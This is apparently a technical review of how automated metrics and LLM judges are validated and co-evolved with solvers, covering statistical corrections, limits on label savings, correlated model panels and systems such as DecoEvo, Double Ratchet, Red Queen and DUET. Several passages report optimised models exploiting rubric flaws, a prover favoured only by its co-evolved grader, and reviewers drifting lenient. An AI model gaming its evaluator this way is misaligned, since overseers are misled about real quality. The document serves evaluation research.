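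$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

Here $\tilde s$ is the metric's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) and *s* is the reference verdict. The first term is the share of *N* unlabelled outputs that the metric passes. The second is the average difference between the reference and metric verdicts on *n* labelled outputs.

Suppose the metric passes 70% of 10,000 unlabelled answers. People label a random sample of another 200 answers from the same solver and pass 120 (60%). The metric passes 142 of those 200 (71%), so it overstates the pass rate by 11 points, and the corrected estimate is 70 − 11 = 59%.

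How precise this is depends on how often the metric and the people differ on individual answers. Say that the metric passed 30 answers that people failed, and failed 8 that people passed. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 3.0 points, against 3.5 points for the 200 labels alone. A refinement takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the labels, and gives the corrected estimate the weight

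$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(s, \tilde s)}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

which is 0.64 in this example. The estimate becomes 59.4% and the standard error falls to 2.8 points. Human labels alone would need about 310 answers to reach that precision, so the 10,000 metric scores were worth about 110 labels.

The correction is unbiased even if the metric is bad, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of answers from the solver being tested. But the metric's bias depends on the solver, so if a loop changes the solver in every round, the developer needs new labels for each round in which they want a trustworthy figure.

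An older method uses error rates that somebody has already measured. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that the metric accepts) and $\rho^-$ is the false-negative rate (the share of right outputs that it rejects), the share of outputs that the metric accepts is

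$$\text{accepted} = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-) \times \text{truly correct}$$

and rearranging gives

$$\text{truly correct} = \frac{\text{accepted} - \rho^+}{1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-}$$

Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepts only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejects 39.2% of right ones. If it accepts 40% of a solver's answers, the corrected success rate is (0.40 − 0.02) / (0.608 − 0.02) = 0.38 / 0.588 = 65%. Dividing by 0.588 also makes any sampling error in the 40% figure 1.7 times as large.

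This method needs no new labels for each solver, but it assumes that the metric's error rates are the same for every solver, which may not be true. Training might teach a solver to write wrong answers that look right without improving it. If that raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 20%, the metric would accept 46% of the answers, and correcting with the old rates would give an estimated success rate of 75%. The 2.0% figure may already underestimate the rate in real use, because it was measured on artificially corrupted answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* addresses part of this problem.

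That 2026 work accounts for both error rates in its estimate and lets them differ between kinds of output, though a developer would presumably need some labels for each kind.

### The limit on savings

Dorner and colleagues proved how much any such method can save. If $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation between the metric's verdicts and the reference verdicts, metric scores can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

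$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

however many scores there are. Put another way, the share of labels that the developer saves is at most $\rho^2$. In the example above $\rho^2$ is 0.36, so even a million metric scores could not have made the 200 labels worth more than 314.

$\rho^2$ is provably at most one half whenever the judge agrees with ground truth at least 50% of the time but no more often than the solver succeeds. A judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can therefore reduce the number of ground-truth labels needed by at most half.

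The number of labels a judge can save depends on which errors it makes, as well as how often it agrees with ground truth. Suppose a solver gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with ground truth on 90 of the 100. If the judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, it can save 44% of the labels. If it catches five wrong answers and rejects five right ones, it can save only 20%. A judge that passed 90% of answers at random would agree with ground truth 82% of the time and, on average, give the correct success rate, but it would save no labels.

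High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of solvers either. A judge with 85% agreement can overstate one solver's success rate by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so agreement alone guarantees the right order only for solvers more than 30 points apart. Suppose a judge marks 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, 80 of which are right. Solver A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, for a true score of 85, while solver B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95. On the 20 questions the judge got wrong, it marks the solvers' right answers as wrong and their wrong answers as right, so it reverses their order, giving A 95 and B 85.

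The proof of the limit assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of labelled outputs and an unbiased estimate that doesn't model which questions are harder. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities instead of verdicts, but only for prediction-powered inference. The condition about accuracy matters most in practice. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the solver, it can at most quadruple the effective number of labels instead of doubling it. Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than producing it, and the limit may not apply in those cases.

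In those experiments, which used models from 2024 and earlier, the gain was nearly always below a factor of two and often much smaller. The exceptions were strong judges evaluating weaker models. In a loop that works, the solver improves relative to a fixed judge, so the judge's scores replace fewer labels over time.

### Wrong references and disputed ones

All of this assumes the reference judgements are correct. Gupta and Joshi cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, which rate steps in mathematical solutions. At an error rate of 11%, a ten-item anchor set has a 69% chance of containing at least one wrong reference. A perfect metric would then score at most 9 out of 10, and a search for a score of 10 would select a candidate that reproduces the mistake over it.

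Some reference judgements come from models. The code-quality test suite in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) has 54 directories of code. Human experts scored 15, and a model calibrated against those experts scored the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

More careful labelling can fix a wrong reference, but sometimes two verdicts are both defensible. Guerdan et al. (2025) call this rating indeterminacy and argue that forcing each rater to pick one verdict can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge. Suppose people label 100 comments as rude or not rude, and 30 of the comments could reasonably go either way. When forced to choose, people call those 30 "not rude". Judge A calls them "rude" and is right on the other 70. Judge B calls them "not rude" but makes ten clear mistakes on the other 70. Agreement with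 the forced choices is 70% for A and 90% for B. If raters could instead mark every verdict they consider reasonable, A would score 100% and B would stay at 90%.

Another response is to give up on a single right answer and compare the model with a typical person. The alternative annotator test (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as the absent one does, with an allowance in the model's favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if it wins this comparison against at least half of the annotators. This is a sensible test of whether a model could take over a person's job, but it is easy to pass when people agree little more often than chance. If annotators choosing between two options match one another 53% of the time, a coin flip would match them 50% of the time, and would pass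 the test given a ten-point allowance and enough data.

### When experts disagree about research

Agreement that low does occur among experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. This task has no answer key, so the reference is the preferences of experienced researchers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. At first, they agreed on the better of two proposals only 53% of the time. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. When a researcher was strongly confident in a revised preference, the researchers in the other pair agreed with it 68% of the time.

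Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimated human accuracy at 77% by checking 85 of the pairs against scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. The best model, Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and no other model was clearly better than chance.

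The filtering makes the labels more reliable but the test easier, so 77% is not how often researchers would agree about proposals in general. If the 92 pairs were independent, the Wilson interval around the model's 60% would run from 50% to 69%, but the pairs reuse the same 50 proposals, so the real uncertainty is larger. The gap between the model and the researchers is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

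The weakest model matched about 41% of the labels. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually match between 40% and 60% of them, so a score below half needn't mean that a model systematically disagrees with the experts.

Part of the problem is that the models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

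The labels have problems too. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion. The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. More time would help with both. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. A majority vote can settle the label in those cases without showing that it is correct.

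Measured outcomes avoid some of these problems. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research taste by the results of experiments instead of by experts' preferences. Its 24 human experts each spent 4 to 16 hours reading about the field before they started. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt sets the human baseline. However, running experiments and judging proposals are different skills, so a model's result on one test may not carry over to the other.

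### Panels of models

When human labels are scarce, one substitute is a majority vote among several models. If each model is right more than half the time and their mistakes are independent, the vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how far real panels fall short of this ideal.

The panel had nine models from seven companies, none newer than 2025. Each model read two short texts and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli recorded which items each model got wrong and computed the correlation between those records for all 36 pairs of models. The average was 0.391. The formula for correlated labels then gives

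$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

so nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points on two other sets of texts and on a test of preferences between pairs of answers. A developer still needs reference labels to find out which judge is best.

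All nine models gave the same verdict on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies hardly helped. Errors were only slightly more correlated within a company than between companies, and the pair with the highest correlation, 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy and estimating each judge's error pattern from the votes. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap to an independent panel on any of the four tests.

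Some of these shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people didn't choose, since the reference is a majority vote on texts that are often ambiguous. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli's comparison with people is less secure. Panels of ten simulated annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, but the simulation drew each vote independently from the same human verdicts that supplied the reference. Ten real people who share a background or a set of instructions might do worse.

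Correlated errors are most harmful when a panel of models supplies the reference judgements for testing another model, because any mistake the panel shares with that model counts as agreement. Zhang, Li and colleagues used a vote of three models in this way. If those models' errors were as correlated as the ones Kohli measured, the three votes would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. Adding more models would not reveal a mistake that all of them make, but a modest number of careful human labels on the same outputs might.

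## How are metrics evolved, and what evidence is given that they work?

A metric that changes during a run needs reference judgements even more than a fixed one does, because a higher score may only mean that the metric has become more lenient.

### Choosing a metric by the solver's score

*DecoEvo* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026) improves two sets of written instructions, one for a solver and one for a rubric generator, which writes a new rubric for every question. A judge model marks each answer on each criterion, and the answer's score is the weighted average of its marks. The paper explains why the simplest selection rule, keeping whichever version of the instructions gives the solver the higher score, goes wrong.

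Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for accuracy, 2 for clarity and 3 for warning about drug interactions. If the solver's answers are accurate and clear but never include the warning, they score 0.7. A new version of the generator that drops the warning criterion raises the score to 1.0, though the answers haven't changed. Another version keeps that criterion and adds 4 points for saying when to see a doctor, which the solver also omits, so the score falls to 0.5. Selecting by the solver's score would keep the rubric that overlooks a safety problem and reject the more thorough one.

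To see how much harm this does, Chen and colleagues ran a control that selected changes to both sets of instructions by score. Each benchmark's official grader, which plays no part in the optimisation, then scored the solvers. The averages over five benchmarks of medical, writing and research questions, on a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Method | GPT-4o | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 61.2 | 59.1 | 62.0 |
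| Solver improves, metric stays fixed | 61.7 | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Both change, selected by score | 60.2 | 59.6 | 62.2 |
| DecoEvo | 64.8 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Selecting by score did worse than using a fixed metric with all three models, and with GPT-4o it left the solver worse than it started. The gaps are small but larger than the variation between repeated runs.

DecoEvo uses two audits to choose between versions of the rubric generator. In the first, a model reads the question and the rubric, without any answers, and looks for missing requirements. The second uses pairs of answers that the rubric scored almost equally. A model decides which answer is better without seeing the rubric, then reads the rubric and explains what it missed. The system accepts a new version of the generator if it clearly improves on at least one audit and doesn't get much worse on the other. This comparison uses questions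 that the program revising the generator never saw.

This removes the incentive to make rubrics easier but adds no outside knowledge of quality. The same underlying model acts as solver, rubric writer, judge and auditor, and the optimisation uses no human labels. If the model can't recognise a dangerous omission in an answer, it probably won't recognise one in a rubric either. The gains in the table are task scores, so they are evidence that the audits improve solvers, but they don't measure how well the final rubrics agree with experts.

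### Ten labels and many small detectors

In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang and colleagues present Double Ratchet, a system that evolves a metric and a solver's skills together. The metric combines small detectors. For a database query, one detector might check whether the query runs and another whether it returns an empty table. An evolutionary search, guided by only ten labels, tries combinations of detectors, creates variants of the ones that do well and retires the others.

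The search rewards agreement with the ten anchor items and consensus about unlabelled outputs. The team then audits the metric against a second anchor set, which the search does not use, to guard against scores that are high by chance. The finished metric is a set of checks that a person can inspect, which is an advantage over a judge model.

The metric guides a second loop in which the solver creates, revises and retires its own skills, which are written instructions for recurring kinds of work. Such skills can easily fail to improve results. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same team, cites an evaluation in which skills written by language models added 0.0 percentage points compared with having no skills.

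To judge the evolved metric, the team also ran the skill loop with ground truth in place of the metric and compared the gains in task score. If ground truth raises a solver's score from 50% to 60% and the evolved metric raises it from 50% to 59%, the retained lift is 90%. Double Ratchet retained between 88% and 110% of the lift on held-out tasks in programming, database queries and report writing.

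Report writing has no ground truth, so for that task the evolved metric was compared with the best available rubric. A figure above 100% means the evolved metric produced a better solver than the ground truth or rubric did. This could be due to luck in the search or, for reports, a flaw in the rubric.

The evolved skills exploited a flaw in the rubric. An independent judge exposed the problem, and the team fixed it by adding one detector. A judge with knowledge of the task then preferred the evolved reports to the pre-evolution ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. If 30% of all pairs were ties, for example, the evolved reports would have won 54% of all pairs and lost 16%. The episode is good evidence that outside checks are needed, but the 77% figure measures the quality of the reports rather than the validity of the metric.

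The team also removed parts of the design to test which ones matter. The metric collapsed into an empty detector when they removed the safeguards based on the anchor set, but not when they removed the process that creates and retires detectors. A likely explanation is that detectors can easily reach consensus by flagging nothing. Even one flawed output with a correct label counts against such a metric.

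These results reasonably support keeping a few labels in the evolution loop, but they provide much less evidence of how accurate the metric became. The paper's abstract gives no figure for how often the finished metric agreed with the held-out anchor set, which would be the most direct evidence this design could produce.

### Replacing the evaluator at checkpoints

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also relies on labels, but it lets the metric change only at set points in the search. The system descends from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2003 design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Later versions replace the proof with testing. They keep an archive of programs, edit the promising ones and judge the results by the same fixed standard throughout. In the University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the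 evaluator* (2026), the Red Queen team say that their own long searches stalled under a fixed evaluation procedure.

Each entry in the Red Queen archive contains a solver (such as a program that writes research papers), an evaluator (such as a program that reviews them) and an agent that edits the code of the whole entry, including its own. At each step, the search either edits a promising entry to make a new one or tests an existing entry on one task and records a success or a failure.

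The search runs in epochs, and during each one a single frozen evaluator scores every solver. Meanwhile, the search creates new evaluators and tests them on an anchor set, such as research papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, the system promotes the evaluator with the best anchor score, or keeps the current one if there is a tie. Epochs end at powers of two, so each is about twice as long as the one before.

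The anchor score is deliberately cautious. If an evaluator got *S* items right and *F* wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution, which is roughly the accuracy that it has a 95% chance of exceeding:

| Anchor items right | Accuracy | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 0.62 |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 0.84 |

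An evaluator that got all five of its items right therefore ranks below one that got 70 of 100 right. This makes it harder for a new evaluator to be promoted by luck, but luck can still matter because the 95% applies to a single evaluator chosen in advance, and the system promotes the best of many.

Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a mistaken promotion can cost. Let $Q(e)$ be evaluator *e*'s true score on the whole anchor set and $b(e)$ its estimated score, and suppose that every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true value. If $e_{new}$ has the highest estimate and $e^*$ is really the best candidate, then

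$$Q(e_{new}) \ge b(e_{new}) - \eta \ge b(e^*) - \eta \ge Q(e^*) - 2\eta$$

The first and last steps each allow an error of up to $\eta$, and the middle step holds because $e_{new}$ had the highest estimate. Suppose $\eta$ is 5 points. The current evaluator, with a true score of 80, might get an estimate of 75.5, while a challenger with a true score of 71 gets 76. The system would then promote the challenger, which is 9 points worse. The largest possible drop in true score is 10 points.

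The size of $\eta$ depends on how thoroughly the system has tested the candidates. The cautious score is 6 points below observed accuracy for an evaluator with 90 of 100 right, but 39 points below for one with 5 of 5 right. If all the candidates have answered the same 100 items, the cautious score ranks them correctly and the system loses nothing. The risk comes from uneven testing, and with a cautious score the mistake will usually be to pass over a good new evaluator.

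The guarantee covers only the anchor set. In the paper-reviewing experiments, people wrote the anchor papers, but the evaluator in the loop scores papers written by a model. The evaluator can keep improving on the human-written papers without improving on the model-written ones.

After promoting a new evaluator, the system deletes every score that depended on the old one, because keeping them would mix two standards in one ranking. It keeps results from fixed benchmarks, and it keeps the outputs so that the new evaluator can rescore them when the search returns to an entry. In a control that didn't delete old scores, rankings before and after a promotion had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator had little influence on the search.

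Another control kept the same reviewer throughout. By the end, that reviewer accepted all 75 of its writer's validation papers but judged only 78% of the anchor papers correctly, the lowest accuracy of the four versions tested. The three versions that replaced their reviewers had anchor accuracies of 91% to 95% and accepted about 90% of their writers' papers. A developer who looked only at acceptance rates would have ranked the least accurate reviewer's writer first. The other versions' anchor accuracies are probably somewhat inflated, because the search promoted reviewers for doing well on the anchor papers.

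### What the code reviewer contributed

The clearest results come from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software tasks, because its tests determine whether a program works. The Red Queen search used those tests together with an evolving code reviewer, which reads the task and the proposed change but not the tests. The baseline, HGM-H, is a similar search with no evolving reviewer. The best Red Queen coder passed 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the best HGM-H coder.

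There were only 28 held-out tasks, so these figures correspond to 23 and 21 tasks. The 95% Wilson interval around 23 of 28 runs from 64% to 92%. When the same two coders ran with more reasoning effort, the Red Queen coder led by two tasks at the medium setting and one at the high. On Polyglot, a larger coding benchmark, the corresponding scores were 119 and 116 of 166, although the Red Queen search needed fewer tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes).

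Even if the lead is real, the reviewers' verdicts may not have produced it. Iacob and colleagues compared every verdict with the test result for the same change:

| Code reviewer | Anchor score | Working changes accepted | Faulty changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six before the last | 0.19 to 0.36 | 89% to 100% | 82% to 100% |
| The last | 0.48 | 35% | 21% |

The first six reviewers accepted nearly everything, so their verdicts gave the search almost no information. The best coder appeared after the third of eleven promotions, long before the last reviewer took over. The gain of two tasks is therefore not evidence that an accurate reviewer guided the search.

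The paper's more plausible explanation is that working on the reviewer improved code that the coder also used. Of the accepted edits that changed code, 83% affected shared parts or both roles. For instance, the first edit in the winning coder's ancestry redesigned the reviewer and gave the coder a checklist for meeting the task's requirements. Evolving an evaluator may be a good way to find such improvements, whether or not its scores are accurate.

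The last reviewer was more accurate than an earlier one, but the gain was limited because it also rejected more working changes. On 337 changes that both had judged, the share of faulty changes accepted fell from 85% to 19%, while the share of working changes accepted fell from 89% to 47%. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of change rose from 0.52 to 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50.

Labels seem to matter for this method too. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted it in *Verify by Doing* to run without a labelled anchor. The adapted version beat an earlier search method by 33.7% to 31.8% on one benchmark and tied with it at 41.2% on another.

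### Who computed the score?

DeepSWE tests code without relying on reviewers' opinions. Proofs written in ordinary language have no such tests, so the Red Queen team used a panel of three language models to grade proofs of 20 Olympiad problems on a scale of 0 to 7. One grader came from earlier work, one came from the HGM-H search, and one had evolved alongside the Red Queen prover.

The Red Queen prover averaged 4.33 and a hand-built baseline averaged 4.07. Without the grader that evolved with the prover, the averages are 4.03 and 4.08. That grader must therefore have given the Red Queen prover about 4.95 and the baseline about 4.05, so it accounts for the entire lead. The numbers of proofs that received full marks follow the same pattern:

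| Grader | Red Queen prover | Hand-built baseline |
|---|---|---|
| From earlier work | 8 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| From the HGM-H search | 9 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Evolved with the prover | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 |

During the search, a proof counted as a success only if the current grader gave it full marks. On that measure, the Red Queen prover beats the baseline only when scored by the grader that evolved with it, as one would expect if the prover had learned what that particular grader rewards. The differences are also small compared with the standard error of each three-grader average, which is about 0.4.

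The other possibility is that the prover's own grader is right and the other two are wrong. It was the most accurate of the graders tested against human marks, and a later revision made it give credit for correct proofs that are terse or differ from the model solution. If the prover writes proofs like that, the other graders might undervalue them. But the accuracy advantage may be slight. In a separate experiment with a different model, the full Red Queen method produced a grader that matched human marks exactly on 67.3% of 548 proofs, compared with 65.7% for a grader from a search that never replaced its guiding evaluator. Both figures have intervals of about ten points on either side. Human experts could decide between the two explanations by marking the forty proofs, but only automated graders scored them.

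Iacob and colleagues publish the averages without their own grader. They argue that the result is still good because the prover matches a pipeline that people designed specifically for Olympiad problems and beats the HGM-H prover, which averages 3.60 from the other two graders. Their argument seems fair, but matching the baseline is a weaker result than the "best mean score" in the paper's abstract.

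Machine translation has the same problem, which Pombal et al. (2025) call metric interference. It occurs when developers use the same or related metrics to improve a system and to evaluate it. In the 2025 WMT contest, COMET22 agreed better with annotators after the organisers removed the systems tuned to particular metrics. Tuned systems can therefore make a metric less accurate for everyone who uses it to compare systems.

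A score can be biased even when the metric that guided the system is not on the panel. Li et al. (2025) describe preference leakage, in which a judge favours a solver that learned from data written by the judge or by a related model. Self-preference is a simpler form of the problem. Iacob and colleagues cite findings that judges favour text from their own model, and can do so even when that text is worse.

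This is relevant to the Red Queen paper-writing results, which look much better than the proof results at first. The best Red Queen writer and the HGM-H writer each produced 100 papers, and four automated reviewers decided which to accept:

| Reviewer | Accuracy on human papers | HGM-H writer's papers accepted | Red Queen writer's papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana | 63% | 1% | 5% |
| DGM-H | 73% | 12% | 40% |
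| HGM-H | 88% | 64% | 86% |
| Red Queen | 80% | 10% | 31% |

The average acceptance rate rises from 21.8% to 40.5%. Excluding the Red Queen reviewer, it rises from 25.7% to 43.7%, and every reviewer on the panel prefers the Red Queen writer. Unlike the lead in proof writing, this lead doesn't depend on the team's own evaluator.

However, all four reviewers and both writers ran on the same model, GPT-5.5. The reviewers had different instructions, but they could share a bias toward GPT-5.5's writing, and a search for papers they accept would tend to exploit it. There is some evidence of this bias. The HGM-H reviewer accepts 45% of the human papers, close to the true rate of 50%, but 64% and 86% of the machine-written ones. It is the most accurate reviewer in the table on human papers and by far the most lenient on machine-written ones. The writers may be better than most human researchers in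 the sample, but it is more likely that the reviewer's accuracy on human papers doesn't carry over to machine-written ones.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct this leniency during the search. When a new reviewer replaces an old one, the machine-written papers that the old one had accepted go into an adversarial pool, and later reviewers earn credit for rejecting them:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_+ + \tfrac{1}{4}\,p_- + \tfrac{1}{4}\,r$$

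Here $p_+$ is the share of good human papers accepted, $p_-$ is the share of weak human papers rejected, and $r$ is the share of the pool rejected. A reviewer with $p_+$, $p_-$ and $r$ of 80%, 80% and 20% scores 0.65. A reviewer with 70%, 80% and 70% ranks higher, with 0.725, although it is less accurate on human papers.

The resulting Red Queen reviewer accepts 32% of human papers and about 30% of the Red Queen writers' papers, which the team take as a sign that it is equally strict with both. That follows only if the papers are equally good, and no human reviewer read the machine-written ones. The formula also treats every paper in the pool as bad, so it rewards the reviewer for rejecting any that deserved acceptance. The code reviewer in the DeepSWE search evolved with a similar pool, which might partly explain why it rejected so many working changes.

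### How far an outside judge helps

An obvious safeguard is to check the result with a grader that played no part in the optimisation. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, a toolkit for grading with rubrics, used rubric scores to revise an agent's skill and then had a second grader, GPT-5.4-mini, assess the result. On the second grader's scores, the revision raised performance from 0.58 to 0.74, and a skill curated by experts scored 0.78. A gain that large would be unlikely if the revision had only suited the first grader's quirks, unless the second grader shared them.

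Rao and Callison-Burch also measured how much a score depends on which model grades the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each graded three AI research assistants on 65 questions, using the same 931 criteria. OpenAI's assistant scored 0.62 with Claude as judge and 0.77 with Gemini. A developer who changed judges between two versions of a system could easily mistake that difference for an improvement in the system.

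The two judges ranked the three assistants in the same order, with Google's Gemini assistant first. Its lead over OpenAI's was 0.07 with Claude as judge and 0.04 with Gemini as judge, and only the 0.07 lead was statistically significant. So the Gemini judge showed no sign of favouring the assistant from its own family.

Outside judges can also disagree about which outputs are better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) compares two held-out judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On those prompts, answers that one judge rated highly tended to get lower ratings from the other, so a solver's apparent improvement could depend on which judge the developer chose.

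## When task score and agreement are both measured, do they rise together?

Better metrics usually produce better solvers when the metrics differ greatly in quality, but when they are similar, the solver's task score is a poor guide to which one agrees better with reference judgements. DUET, in which a solver and a grader improve together, is a useful test because Gao and colleagues measured the two agents separately.

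### How DUET works

After the grader assesses a batch of the solver's attempts, an update agent rewrites the grader's system prompt (its standing instructions) in odd-numbered rounds and the solver's in even-numbered rounds. Changing one prompt at a time makes it easier to tell which change helped when the same tasks come up again.

The update agent reads the critiques, the files the solver produced and the history of earlier rounds, and it searches the web for current advice. It sees no reference answers. Its first rewrite of each prompt can be any length, but later rewrites are limited to about four separate edits, falling to two over the run. Claude Opus 4.8 fills all three roles in the main experiments. Both prompts start empty, apart from a short protocol that one benchmark requires.

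DUET prefers tasks whose scores have been changing. Once it has run every task twice, it ranks task *i* by

$$u_i = \mu_i + \sqrt{\frac{c\,\ln(\min(t-1,\,w))}{N_i}}$$

where *t* is the current round, $\mu_i$ is the average size of the change in the task's score from one attempt to the next, $N_i$ is the number of such changes in the last *w* rounds, and *c* is 0.01. Suppose *w* is 10 and the run is past its tenth round. A task with four recent changes averaging 0.30 gets 0.30 + 0.08 = 0.38, and a task with a single recent change of 0.05 gets 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. The reasoning is that a changing score means that the task is still exposing weaknesses in one of the agents, though an erratic grader would also make scores move.

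### Results on four benchmarks

The team used τ²-Bench (customer-service conversations), Finance Agent Benchmark (long answers to financial questions), SpreadsheetBench (edits to Excel workbooks) and GDPval (professional tasks, limited here to those that call for a workbook). Each has its own reference evaluator, which produced the solver's test score. In the baseline run for retained lift, the reference evaluator also replaced the grader during optimisation, and only the solver's prompt changed.

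| Benchmark | Solver at start | Solver after DUET | Solver guided by reference evaluator | Retained lift | Grader agreement at start | Grader agreement after DUET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 80.3 | 89.4 | 86.1 | 157% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Finance | 92.8 | 96.5 | 96.0 | 116% | 67.9% | 75.0% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 72.6 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 100% | 71.9% | 72.8% |
| GDPval | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 | 63% | 68.4% | 78.5% |

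The solver and the grader both improved on all four benchmarks, but the sizes of their gains don't match. The grader improved most on GDPval, which has the lowest retained lift, and least on τ²-Bench, which has the highest. The solver improved most on SpreadsheetBench, where it gained 12.1 points and the grader gained 0.9.

Each of these percentages is an average of three runs, and the gap between DUET and the run guided by the reference evaluator is less than two standard errors on every benchmark. So it isn't clear that a grader can guide a run better than the evaluator that scores the benchmark. If it can, one reason may be that the grader writes critiques, which give the update agent more information than τ²-Bench's verdict of success or failure.

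On SpreadsheetBench, a solver can keep nearly all of the lift without any improvement in the grader. Gao and colleagues also ran GEPA, an existing method that rewrites the solver's prompt but does not change the grader. GEPA's solver scored 82.8 with the untrained grader, whose agreement was 71.9%, and 83.0 with the reference evaluator, so it retained 98% of the lift.

### What the grader's agreement means

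The team had the grader score each output separately, then calculated pairwise agreement, giving half credit for ties. The test sets are small, with 95 pairs for spreadsheets, 78 for finance, 34 for GDPval and 25 for τ²-Bench. The rise from 88.7% to 89.3% on τ²-Bench is a total of half a point of credit across three runs.

The pairs also differ in difficulty. For finance, the team kept only pairs in which the worse answer had more citations, so a grader that only counted citations would score 0%. For GDPval, they kept pairs in which the worse workbook looked more complete. In the other two benchmarks, each pair has one success and one failure, one from Claude Opus 4.8 and the other from the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. A grader that recognised the stronger model's style might do well on these pairs without checking the work. The 89.3% on τ²-Bench is therefore not evidence that its grader is better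 than the finance grader, which scored 75.0%.

No people judged the outputs. On the finance benchmark, a language model produced both the solver's test score and the reference preferences for the pairs, so a bias in that model could inflate both the score and the agreement.

The reported grader may also not be the one that guided the reported solver. After each round, DUET tests both agents on a few labelled validation tasks (only three for GDPval) and saves the best version of each independently, so the two can come from different rounds. On GDPval, this procedure gave a solver score of 52.2 and grader agreement of 78.5%. Taking the final versions after a fixed 50 rounds instead gave a solver score of 53.1 and grader agreement of 74.0%. Choosing by validation made no clear difference to the solver but may have added a few points to the grader's agreement.

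### Where the two come apart

Gao and colleagues tried many variants of DUET on the finance benchmark, which makes a fairer comparison because the test tasks and pairs stay the same:

| Version of DUET | Solver | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.5 | 75.0% |
| Twice the edit budget | 95.7 | 74.2% |
| Published prompts at the start | 95.0 | 73.3% |
| More exploration when choosing tasks | 94.9 | 71.2% |
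| Both prompts rewritten every round | 95.4 | 70.1% |
| No exploration when choosing tasks | 94.8 | 69.5% |
| Harmful prompts at the start | 95.8 | 68.8% |
| No limit on edits | 95.7 | 67.2% |
| Tasks taken in turn | 95.9 | 62.7% |

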